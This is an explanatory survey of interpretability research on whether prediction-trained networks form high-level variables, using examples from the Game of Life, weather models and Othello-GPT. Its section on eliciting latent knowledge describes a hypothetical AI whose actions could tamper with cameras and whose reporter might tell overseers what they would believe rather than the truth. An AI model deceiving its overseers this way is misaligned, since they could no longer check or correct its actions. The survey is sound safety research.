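# Evidence that networks trained on low-level prediction form high-level internal variables

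## What it means for a predictor to contain high-level variables

Neural networks trained only to predict fine-grained data sometimes form internal quantities that describe the same situation at a larger scale. Researchers have found representations of board positions in networks that predict game moves, and representations of storms in networks that predict wind and pressure at points on a map. The training data had no labels for either. These findings bear on a thought experiment from 2021 about a predictor that simulates the world in minute detail and has no separate part representing any of the objects people care about. If a powerful AI system worked that way, people could have great trouble finding out what it had inferred about the world.

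Here, low-level prediction means training a network only to predict fine-grained data, such as the next move, pixel, particle position or grid value. A high-level variable is a quantity that describes a situation more compactly or abstractly than the predicted data do.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. Each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and a dead cell with exactly three comes alive. All other cells are dead at the next step.

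From these rules come patterns that travel. Eppstein (2000), in *Searching for Spaceships*, describes gliders and spaceships as small patterns that move across space. A glider consists of five live cells which, after four steps in empty space, reappear one square to the right and one square down (rotated copies travel along the other diagonals). One stage of it looks like this, with # for a live cell:

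```
. # .
. . #
# # #
```

The rules contain nothing about gliders. They apply to single cells and their neighbours, and the motion is a consequence.

*Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (Bibin and Dereventsov, 2024) gives a neural network with just 23 adjustable numbers that computes one step of the game. A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a fixed curve. The units' outputs are called activations. After training, the weights are fixed, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

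In this network the first layer has two units, which repeat the same calculation at every cell. Write n for the number of live neighbours and c for the cell's own state, 1 if alive and 0 if dead. The two activations at that cell are

a₁ = tanh(n + 0.6c − 2.4)
a₂ = tanh(n + 0.4c − 3.6)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The second layer computes 2a₁ − 2a₂ − 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. For a dead cell with three live neighbours the activations are 0.54 and −0.54, and the output is 1.15, which rounds to 1: the cell comes alive. With two live neighbours the output for the same cell is 0.08, so it stays dead. A live cell with four live neighbours gives −0.38, which becomes zero, and the cell dies.

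Bibin and Dereventsov worked out these weights from the rules, but normally weights are found by training. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. A common choice is the average squared difference; an output of 1.15 where the right answer is 1 has a squared difference of about 0.02. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Boston University's course notes *Neural Networks I* work through one such step for a network with a single hidden unit, and the loss on its one training example falls from 2 to 0.437.

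Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, trained networks of nearly this design. They gave each network a million random boards, each paired with its state one or more steps later. They calculated the loss from the cells alone, which makes this a clear case of low-level prediction. The smallest network that can do the one-step task, with 25 weights in their version, learned it from only 3 of 64 random starting points. Networks at least three times as wide learned it more than half the time.

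A network that has learned the rule predicts every cell correctly, and therefore every glider's path. It could do this whether or not anything inside it represents a glider.

### Implied, encoded and used

Suppose the hand-built network receives a grid containing the glider drawn above. The grid implies that a glider is present, in the sense that anyone who has the cells can work it out. But the activations might not encode the glider, meaning they might not hold this fact in a form a simple reader could pick out. Even if they did, the network might not use that encoding to make its prediction.

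The cell at the centre of the glider is dead and has five live neighbours, so the two activations there are 0.99 and 0.89. All 56 arrangements of five live cells around a dead one give this same pair, and only eight of them are gliders, so neither activation at that position marks a glider. The first activation is still enough to tell whether each cell is alive, so a reader could rebuild the whole grid from the activations and search it for gliders. But the reader, rather than the network, would then be identifying them.

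How much processing to allow when reading a variable out of a network's state is partly a matter of convention. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. In the loosest usage, which is fairly common in machine learning, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it. By that standard, both the small network and the bare grid represent gliders. A stricter usage also requires the information to be in a usable format. The standard example of information that isn't is the signal leaving the retina. It contains the identity of the object in view, since it is the brain's only source of visual information, but it needs a lot of further processing before a weighted sum of neural activity can separate one object from another. Many researchers consider information explicitly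 encoded if a weighted sum is enough to extract it.

Information alone is a very weak requirement. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures it as mutual information, the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, roughly how unpredictable it is on average, and H(X | Y) is the unpredictability that remains once Y is given. Any mutual information above zero counts as carrying information, and the measure is symmetric, so smoke and fire carry equal information about each other. For an internal state to represent something, Yetman therefore also requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in circumstances, and that the internal state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A street map of Toronto carries information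 about the ink at the factory that printed it, but the map does not represent the ink because nobody uses that information to navigate.

The causal condition matters because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a state can hold relevant information in an easily readable form while nothing downstream depends on it. Researchers test whether a variable is encoded with probes, which are small models that read the variable from activations. To test whether the network uses the variable, they intervene by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes to match.

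### Hidden states and summaries

A hidden state variable is a high-level variable that isn't given in any single input, so the network has to infer it. For example, to work out where the pieces stand from a list of chess moves, someone has to play the moves through. A summary variable is a function of many fine-grained values that the network already has. A cyclone is a certain arrangement of winds and pressures, so a grid of those values determines its position.

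There is a strong reason to expect a board inside a network that predicts moves. The legal moves depend on which squares are occupied, so a network that reliably predicts them from a move list needs the board or something that does the same job. The board is also close to the finest description of the game, so finding it is compatible with the network being a pure micro-level simulator. Such a predictor tracks only the finest-grained state and its update rule, and does not separately encode larger things.

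Nothing comparable forces a weather network to encode a cyclone. In principle, it could update each grid value from the values around it, much as the Life network updates its cells, and the cyclone would move across the map without any activation representing it. If the activations do encode the cyclone as a distinct quantity, training has produced a larger-scale description that the task did not strictly require. Summary variables therefore bear more directly on whether trained predictors work as pure micro-level simulators.

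*Finding gliders in the game of life*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, describes a thought experiment with both low-level and high-level variables. Scientists can observe only two cells of a Life grid, sensors A and B, which lie 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but this pattern occurs a hundred times as often. Gliders cause it, because a glider moves one diagonal square every four steps and so takes 100 steps to get from A to B.

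The scientists train a model to generate realistic sensor readings. Suppose it works by filling a large grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, running the rules for 1,000 steps and reading off the two sensor cells. The grid is a hidden state that the model learned from two streams of ones and zeros. Gliders are summaries of the grid, and no part of the model is set aside for them. Finding the grid inside such a model would be a remarkable discovery, but it would not amount to finding a glider variable.

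Some variables belong to both categories at different times. For example, a ball in a video is a summary of pixels while it is in view and a hidden state once it rolls behind a box.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an earlier ARC report, explains why this matters for AI safety. It describes the SmartVault, a hypothetical building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. An AI system runs the machinery. The system's main component is a predictor, a network that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, and carries them out.

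Footage can look good even when the outcome is bad. A sequence of actions might leave a fake diamond on the pedestal, or a camera showing an old picture of the room. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow reflect the tampering in its computation, but the people who judge the footage have no access to that information. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained model to report the information it has learned about the world, including things its overseers cannot check.

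An obvious remedy is to attach a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it still answers truthfully in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues show why this could fail by describing two reporters that would both do perfectly in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms and answers from the result. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

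*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of a contest for solutions, describes two cases in which the human simulator and the direct translator differ. In the first, the diamond is safe. In the second, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera so that the footage is identical. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator outputs "Yes" in both cases, while the direct translator outputs "No" in the second. Training cannot reward the right answer in the second case, because nobody could have labelled it correctly. Labelling mistakes add to the problem, because a reporter that reproduces human errors gets a lower loss than one that answers correctly.

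Since the two reporters can match on the training data, developers need another way to favour the direct translator. One option is to add a penalty to the loss for complicated or slow reporters. This may favour the direct translator because the human simulator needs a complete model of how people understand the world, plus the computation to draw conclusions from it, while the direct translator needs something more like a dictionary. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the direct translator can find the diamond by looping over the points and checking which ones contain it. Christiano and colleagues argue that this advantage can disappear if the predictor's variables are far enough from human concepts, and an appendix to their report uses the Game of Life to show how.

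### The Game of Life predictor

In the appendix, the Game of Life is the whole world, and its three rules are the laws of physics. People in this world cannot see individual cells, only the total number of live cells in grids of 1,000 by 1,000.

The predictor has learned the true rules. Its internal state is a probability distribution over cell histories and contains no variable for any object. Each history specifies the state of every cell at every step and obeys the rules throughout. When a new observation comes in, the predictor discards the histories that would have produced different counts and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to one. To predict, it draws a history from the distribution and reads off the later counts.

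People in this world think in terms of objects, which they have inferred from patterns in the counts and listed in a short catalogue. Type A has size four and stays still. Type B has size three and moves back and forth. Type D has size five and moves diagonally, so a D at location (4, 10) at step 30 will be at (5, 11) at step 34. D is the glider, though people do not know which cells make it up. The catalogue also covers how objects arise. It includes "Active", a catch-all for confusing regions that grow and shrink and that emit a D on 2% of steps. People interpret a series of counts by considering possible histories of objects and discarding those that do not fit the counts.

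Suppose someone asks the reporter how probable it is that a D is at a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells for a D, checks each of the predictor's histories for that pattern at that place and time, and adds up the probabilities of those that contain it. If three histories remain, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first and last have the five cells in position, the answer is 0.7. The human simulator takes the counts that each history would produce and infers from them as a human would. If all three histories give the same counts, and a person who saw those counts would be 95% sure of a D, the answer is 0.95, regardless of which histories contain the pattern.

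The direct translator for an object as small as a glider is short, because it needs only a pattern of five cells. (The simplified example ignores the four arrangements a real glider cycles through as it moves, but including them would add little.) The argument depends on larger objects, because the translator has to store every cell of every pattern, and its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human model stores only how objects behave, which Christiano and colleagues assume grows more slowly. A spaceship of 10,000 cells could need 10,000 entries in the translator's dictionary, while people need to know only its size, direction and speed, and where such things come from. At some size the dictionary becomes longer than the entire human model, and a penalty on complexity would then favour the human simulator.

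The same is true of running time. The translator must compare every cell of the pattern with every history. But people who deal with bigger objects are assumed to make correspondingly coarser observations, so the work of human inference grows more slowly than the number of cells. A penalty on computation could therefore also favour the wrong reporter.

These growth rates are assumptions and could be wrong. For example, a large pattern built from repeated parts has a shorter description than a list of its cells, so it would take less memory to store. But the Game of Life predictor does not have to be typical to be a useful counterexample. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that produces an honest reporter however the predictor works, so one conceivable predictor is enough to rule out a proposal, even though they did not think a mismatch at the level of atoms was very likely.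 ARC's contest summary describes another difficult design, a predictor that keeps a list of claims in some internal language and might store a given fact almost anywhere. In the Game of Life predictor, the cells near a location at least determine what is there.

If the predictor has a variable for gliders, the direct translator can read it instead of matching cells. Reading the variable takes about as much computation for a glider as for a spaceship of 10,000 cells. In discussing interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that getting the answer to a question is relatively straightforward if a single neuron holds it. However, a neuron that seems to track the diamond might really track whether a person would believe the diamond is there. The variable also has to play a part in the prediction. Among the signs that a model knows a fact,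 Christiano and colleagues list a feature of its computation that is robustly correlated with the fact, where the correlation is causally responsible for a lower loss. This is close to a variable that the network both encodes and uses, in the terms used above.

How hard translation would be in practice therefore depends on what networks learn when trained on moves, pixels, particles and grids. The Game of Life predictor is a made-up example, defined without gliders, and trained networks may not resemble it.

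## How researchers test for a variable inside a network

To find out whether a trained network resembles the Game of Life predictor, researchers look for variables in its activations. They run the network on many inputs, save the activations from one layer, and label each input with the true value of the variable they are testing for.

### Probes and their scores

A probe learns to predict the labels from the saved activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes

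ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned from the labelled examples, and ŷ is the probe's estimate. For a quantity such as speed, g leaves the result unchanged. For a category, g is usually the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds at least one hidden layer:

ŷ = g(W₂ · ReLU(W₁h))

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra layer lets the probe respond to combinations that a weighted sum cannot capture, such as exactly one of two activations being high.

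Researchers score a probe on examples it did not see in training. For quantities the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value and ȳ is the average of the true values. Suppose four objects have speeds of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the probe's estimates are 3, 4, 5 and 8. The squared errors add up to 2. The squared differences between the true speeds and their average, 5, add up to 20, so R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A probe that always gave the average would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0.

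For rare yes-or-no variables, researchers often use F1. It combines precision, the share of the probe's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that it detects:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When a variable is rare, a useless probe can have high accuracy, but its F1 will be low. If 10 of 10,000 points on a map are inside a storm, and a probe marks 12 points and gets 6 right, its precision is 0.5 (6 of 12), its recall is 0.6 (6 of 10) and its F1 is about 0.55. It is wrong at 10 points (6 false alarms and 4 misses), so its accuracy is 99.9%. A probe that never reports a storm is also 99.9% accurate, but its F1 is 0. Real weather data can be even more lopsided than this, and the data in MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, had about 10,000 points without a tropical cyclone for every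 point with one.

### Why a high score proves little about summaries

A high score does not show that the network uses the variable. For a summary variable, it may not even show that the network encodes it, because the probe may do the summarising. In the Game of Life, a nonlinear probe can find gliders in the raw grid with no network involved. The glider's four stages and four directions of travel give 16 patterns in a window of three by three cells. For each pattern, one hidden unit computes

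ReLU(L − D − 4)

where L is the number of live cells in the five places where the pattern has live cells, and D is the number in the four places where it has dead ones. An exact match has L = 5 and D = 0, so the unit outputs 1. For any other arrangement, L − D is at most 4 and the output is 0. Adding up the 16 units gives 1 if the window contains a glider and 0 if it does not. Repeating them for every window covers the whole grid. (A stricter detector would also require the surrounding cells to be dead.)

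The same probe, with one more layer to recover the cells, would score perfectly on the activations of the hand-built Life network, even though that network has no unit for gliders. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out more generally that if activations preserve everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

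### Controls

The simplest precaution is to limit the probe to a weighted sum. No weighted sum of the nine raw cells can separate gliders from everything else. The glider stage drawn earlier has two live corners and three live edges around a dead centre, and so do 16 arrangements that are not gliders. Averaged over all rotations and reflections, any weighted sum gives the gliders and these other arrangements the same score, so no threshold can separate the two groups. If a linear probe could find gliders in a network's activations, the network would have done part of the computation needed to identify them.

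However, a linear probe can still succeed on raw data if the examples are too alike. If every glider in the test set has the same orientation, stage and position, L − D is enough to identify it, and a linear probe can compute L − D because it is a weighted sum. Researchers can also allow the probe a small hidden layer, or measure how simple a probe can be while remaining accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the second approach, which favours variables that a probe with a short description can extract.

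Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to estimate how much a probe can learn by memorising. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The random labels follow no rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

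| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost anything. Dropout, a common way of restraining a model by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

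Accuracy on a control task depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Hewitt and Liang also found that the first layer of ELMo gave slightly higher accuracy on the linguistic task than the second but lower selectivity, possibly because the identity of each word was easier to read from the first layer.

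Another control is an untrained network of the same shape, with random weights. Random layers can make a variable easier to read by accident. Nine cells have only 512 possible arrangements, so a weighted sum of 512 tanh units with random weights can, in principle, separate gliders from everything else. The variable therefore has to be easier to read from the trained network than from the untrained one before researchers can attribute the result to training. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon, because the analysis tested many brain locations without correcting for chance matches.

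Comparing a probe on the network's activations with a probe on the raw input shows whether the network has made the variable any easier to read. The comparison is fair only if both probes have the same limits. If a linear probe finds cyclones in a grid of winds and pressures as well as it finds them in the activations, its success on the activations is weak evidence that the network formed a variable for cyclones.

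Researchers can also train a stronger model on the raw input to estimate how much of the variable can be recovered from the data. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, using a simulation of a robot finger pushing objects that look the same but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They trained a separate network to estimate these properties directly from the sensor readings. When this network's R² is high and a linear probe's is low, the readings contain information that the probe cannot get from the activations, though the activations may still hold it in a form that is harder to read.

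### Interventions

To find out whether a network uses a variable, researchers change its activations while it runs. Millière and Buckner (2024) explain the idea of cause behind this test in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*. On this account, X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed.

One method is to delete the variable. If a linear probe's weights form the direction w, the modified activations are

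h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which removes the part of h that lies along w. If performance falls, many researchers conclude that the network needed the variable, and if nothing changes, that it did not. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why neither conclusion follows. Suppose the activations hold two copies of a variable y, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Deleting its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second copy. Performance will collapse if later layers read the first copy and hold steady if they read the second, but in both cases the variable is still there.

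Jiang found that in small networks that track how deeply brackets are nested, deleting one direction removed close to a third of task accuracy, yet a newly fitted probe could read the depth as well as before. Jiang therefore keeps fitting probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe does better than chance, then compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. In a pretrained network adapted to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones, deleting one direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, while deleting all the directions found this way removed almost all of the accuracy. In the two pretrained models that Jiang reports, the full deletion removed 71% and 89% of accuracy, compared with less than 3% for random directions. The method covers only linear encodings, so a nonlinear copy of the variable could survive.

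Researchers can also put a variable in. In activation patching, they run the network on an input that has the property, copy the relevant part of the activations, and paste it into a run on an input that does not. In steering, they add a multiple of a chosen direction v:

h̃ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average activations for inputs with the property minus the average for inputs without it.

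A convincing intervention changes the output in the specific way the variable implies. Researchers altered the board encoded in Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. In a Life network, changing the supposed glider variable to place the glider one square to the right should shift its predicted cells by the same amount and leave distant patterns unchanged. Random changes of the same size to the network's internal state should not have this effect.

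Summary variables create a further difficulty because the activations usually encode the fine detail too, and the direction v may overlap with it. Adding "glider" might switch on the encodings of five cells, and an ordinary cell-by-cell update would then produce a moving glider. The intervention would look successful even if the network had no separate glider variable. Researchers can check for this by reading the individual cells straight after the change. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that steering can affect several features at once or work through unintended pathways.

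Testing only the forecasts gives even weaker evidence for a summary variable. Tan and colleagues divide how strongly the forecasts depend on a physical property by how strongly the true outcomes depend on it. If extra drag shortens an object's slide by 10 cm and the predicted slide by 5 cm, the ratio is 0.5. But a simulator that works only at the micro level could score a perfect 1, because its predictions would follow the physics even though it never encoded the property.

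### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only the variables that researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead searches for directions that recur in the activations, without labels. In the version that MacMillan and Ouellette applied to GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, the SAE encodes activations h as a list of feature strengths a and then decodes them:

a = TopK(W_enc(h − b))
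ĥ = W_dec a + b

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the encoder produces 0.2, 3.1, −0.5, 1.4 and 0.9, TopK keeps only 3.1 and 1.4. The reconstruction ĥ is 3.1 times the second feature's direction plus 1.4 times the fourth's, plus the constant b. Training adjusts the weights to bring ĥ close to h. MacMillan and Ouellette used a dictionary of 4,096 features, with 32 active at each point on GraphCast's internal mesh.

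The researchers then trained a one-feature probe for each feature in the dictionary. The best probe for detecting tropical cyclones reached an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single number in the original activations. To intervene, they multiplied a feature's strength by 1 + γ, so that γ = 1 doubles it and γ = −1 removes it. They also added back the reconstruction error h − ĥ, so that any change in the forecast came from the feature and not from the SAE's inaccuracy.

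The features an SAE finds depend on how it was trained. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half stay the same when researchers repeat the training from a different random start, though frequent and clearly meaningful features are more stable. A larger dictionary can split one feature into several. A specific feature can also activate in place of a general one, so that a feature for words beginning with S doesn't respond to "short". A network might still encode gliders even if the SAE has no glider feature. When the SAE does have one, Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing the feature removes the concept, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else.

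### Single neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as a well-known neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata thinks most neurons have one main job and develop related offshoots during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of cases in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about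 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

The follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic measurements of a model that sends each piece of text to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In a test against random text, short written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether those neurons would fire on a passage. But some neurons had several unrelated roles.

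In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Changing a remembered fact still usually required altering many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact. In a companion article on safety applications, they found that individual neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

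These results make direct study of neurons more promising but may not mean that large networks are simple. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

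The cyclone result in GraphCast is consistent with the newer work because the two use "neuron" differently. MacMillan and Ouellette tested the numbers that GraphCast passes from layer to layer, while Goodfire and Anthropic studied hidden units inside the layers. One of GraphCast's hidden units might track cyclones much better than those numbers do. Researchers could read that unit without an SAE, whose features depend on its training run, but they would still need controls and interventions to show what the unit does.

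### A ladder of evidence

The highest of the four levels of evidence for a variable is consistent use across tasks, which requires more than one successful intervention to show. If a weather model uses a cyclone variable, strengthening that variable should change winds, pressure and later movement together, across different oceans and seasons. Steering directions often fail this kind of test because a direction found in one dataset may not work in another.

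| Level | Evidence | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe predicts the variable on new examples | The probe computes the variable itself |
| More decodable than in the controls | A limited probe does better on the trained network than on the raw input, an untrained copy or random labels | The network never uses the variable |
| Causally effective | Changing the variable changes the output as expected, and random changes do not | The change works through fine detail, or only in a few situations |
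| Used consistently across tasks | The same change has the right effects on different predictions and in new conditions | Other parts of the network do the same job in another way |

A pure micro-level simulator reaches the lowest level for every summary variable, because its state contains all the detail needed to compute it. A network can also use a variable without passing the probe tests. Tan and colleagues found that forecasts depended correctly on drag even though linear probes decoded drag poorly.

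## Board states in networks trained to predict moves

The best-known search for a hidden state variable involves the board game Othello. Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move misses a turn.

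Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. It receives a list such as "C5, C6, C7" and gives a probability for each possible next move. It has 60 input symbols, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. The list does not include who made each move or which discs changed colour. Nothing in it shows that there is a board, since C4 and C5 are just two different symbols.

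The middle of the board looks like this during one possible opening, with B for a black disc and W for a white one:

```
     Start         After C5       After C5, C6
    3 4 5 6        3 4 5 6        3 4 5 6
 C  . . . .     C  . . B .     C  . . B W
 D  . B W .     D  . B B .     D  . B W .
 E  . W B .     E  . W B .     E  . W B .
```

Black's move to C5 traps the white disc at D5 against the black one at E5, so D5 turns black. White's reply at C6 traps D5 diagonally against E4, so it turns white again. Black may now play D6, which traps D5 against D4. If D5 were still black, D6 would be illegal. The list of moves cannot mention D5, because the centre squares have no symbols, so the network has to infer D5's colour from moves elsewhere. This makes the board a hidden state variable.

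### Finding the board and editing it

Li and colleagues trained one network on 20 million synthetic games, in which both sides chose legal moves at random, and another on about 140,000 championship games. The synthetic-game network's top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorisation, they retrained the network without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

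They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates that they found in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that identified the occupied squares but assigned their colours at random would have an error rate of about 26%, because a little over half of the squares hold a disc on average. Occupied squares are easy to identify because they are the four in the centre plus those in the list of moves. The linear probes therefore learned very little about colour. The nonlinear probe did much better on the trained networks, with an error of 1.7% compared with 26.2% in the same layer of the untrained network.

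A nonlinear probe can do some of the work itself, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises this possibility for Othello-GPT. The untrained network is a partial answer, since the same kind of probe could not work out the colours from its activations. Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used the board. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations h in small steps until the probe read a board B′ that differed in one square:

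h ← h − α ∂L(p(h), B′)/∂h

Here p(h) is the probe's output, L measures how far that output is from B′, and α is the step size. The edit started at the fourth layer and was repeated in every later layer, because those layers also use unedited information and can undo the change.

After editing the network's activations to represent a different board, the researchers compared the N legal moves on that board with the N moves to which the network gave the highest probability. They counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 test positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 tests, the edited board was one that no legal game could produce, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned the right moves for these boards by association, because no game in its training data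 led to one.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board in a nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels were the problem. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player who is about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and it does so linearly. The square D5 shows the difference:

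| Moves so far | Next to move | Colour of D5 | Relative to the next player |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Black | White | Yours |
| C5 | White | Black | Yours |
| C5, C6 | Black | White | Yours |
| C5, C6, C7 | White | White | Mine |

D5 changes colour twice during the first two moves but remains "yours" throughout. Black's move to C7 doesn't change D5's colour, but D5 becomes "mine" because White plays next. The disc at D4 stays black throughout and alternates between "mine" and "yours".

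A linear probe cannot get the colour from this encoding, even if the activations also show whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if Black is next and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. A weighted sum has the form

am + bt + c

Its values for the two black cases add up to 2c, and so do its values for the two white cases. No threshold can therefore put both black cases on one side and both white cases on the other. Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem, since

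ReLU(m + t − 1) + ReLU(−m − t − 1)

equals 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes could succeed by combining a linear board with the turn.

With the new labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for a linear probe with black and white labels. Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations in each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors per position.

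In an earlier blog post, *Actually Othello GPT has a linear emergent world*, Nanda explained that this encoding makes sense because the network predicts both players' moves. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players if the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", but it would need two versions if they were labelled black and white. The result is also a reason for caution about negative findings, because a linear probe can fail on a variable that the network encodes linearly if the researchers define the variable differently.

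### Other networks and rules

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven families of language model, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Trained on the full set of synthetic games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were 3% to 6%.

Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear mapping to align one model's activations with another's, rather than probing for the board. After this mapping, the average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction) was between 69% and 97%, depending on the pair. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, but it is weaker in an important respect, because two networks could have similar activations for other reasons, such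 as both tracking the number of moves played. The networks in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and the ones that learned from synthetic games still predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. The re-test shows that many kinds of model can learn to predict legal moves, but it provides much less evidence about how they do it.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) provides better evidence that the board encoding is general, using variants of Othello with different rules. In one variant only the two outermost trapped discs change colour, and in another the trapped discs disappear. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked in every variant. When a single network had learned both ordinary Othello and a variant, editing its encoding of the variant's board with directions from the ordinary game worked almost as well as using the variant's own directions.

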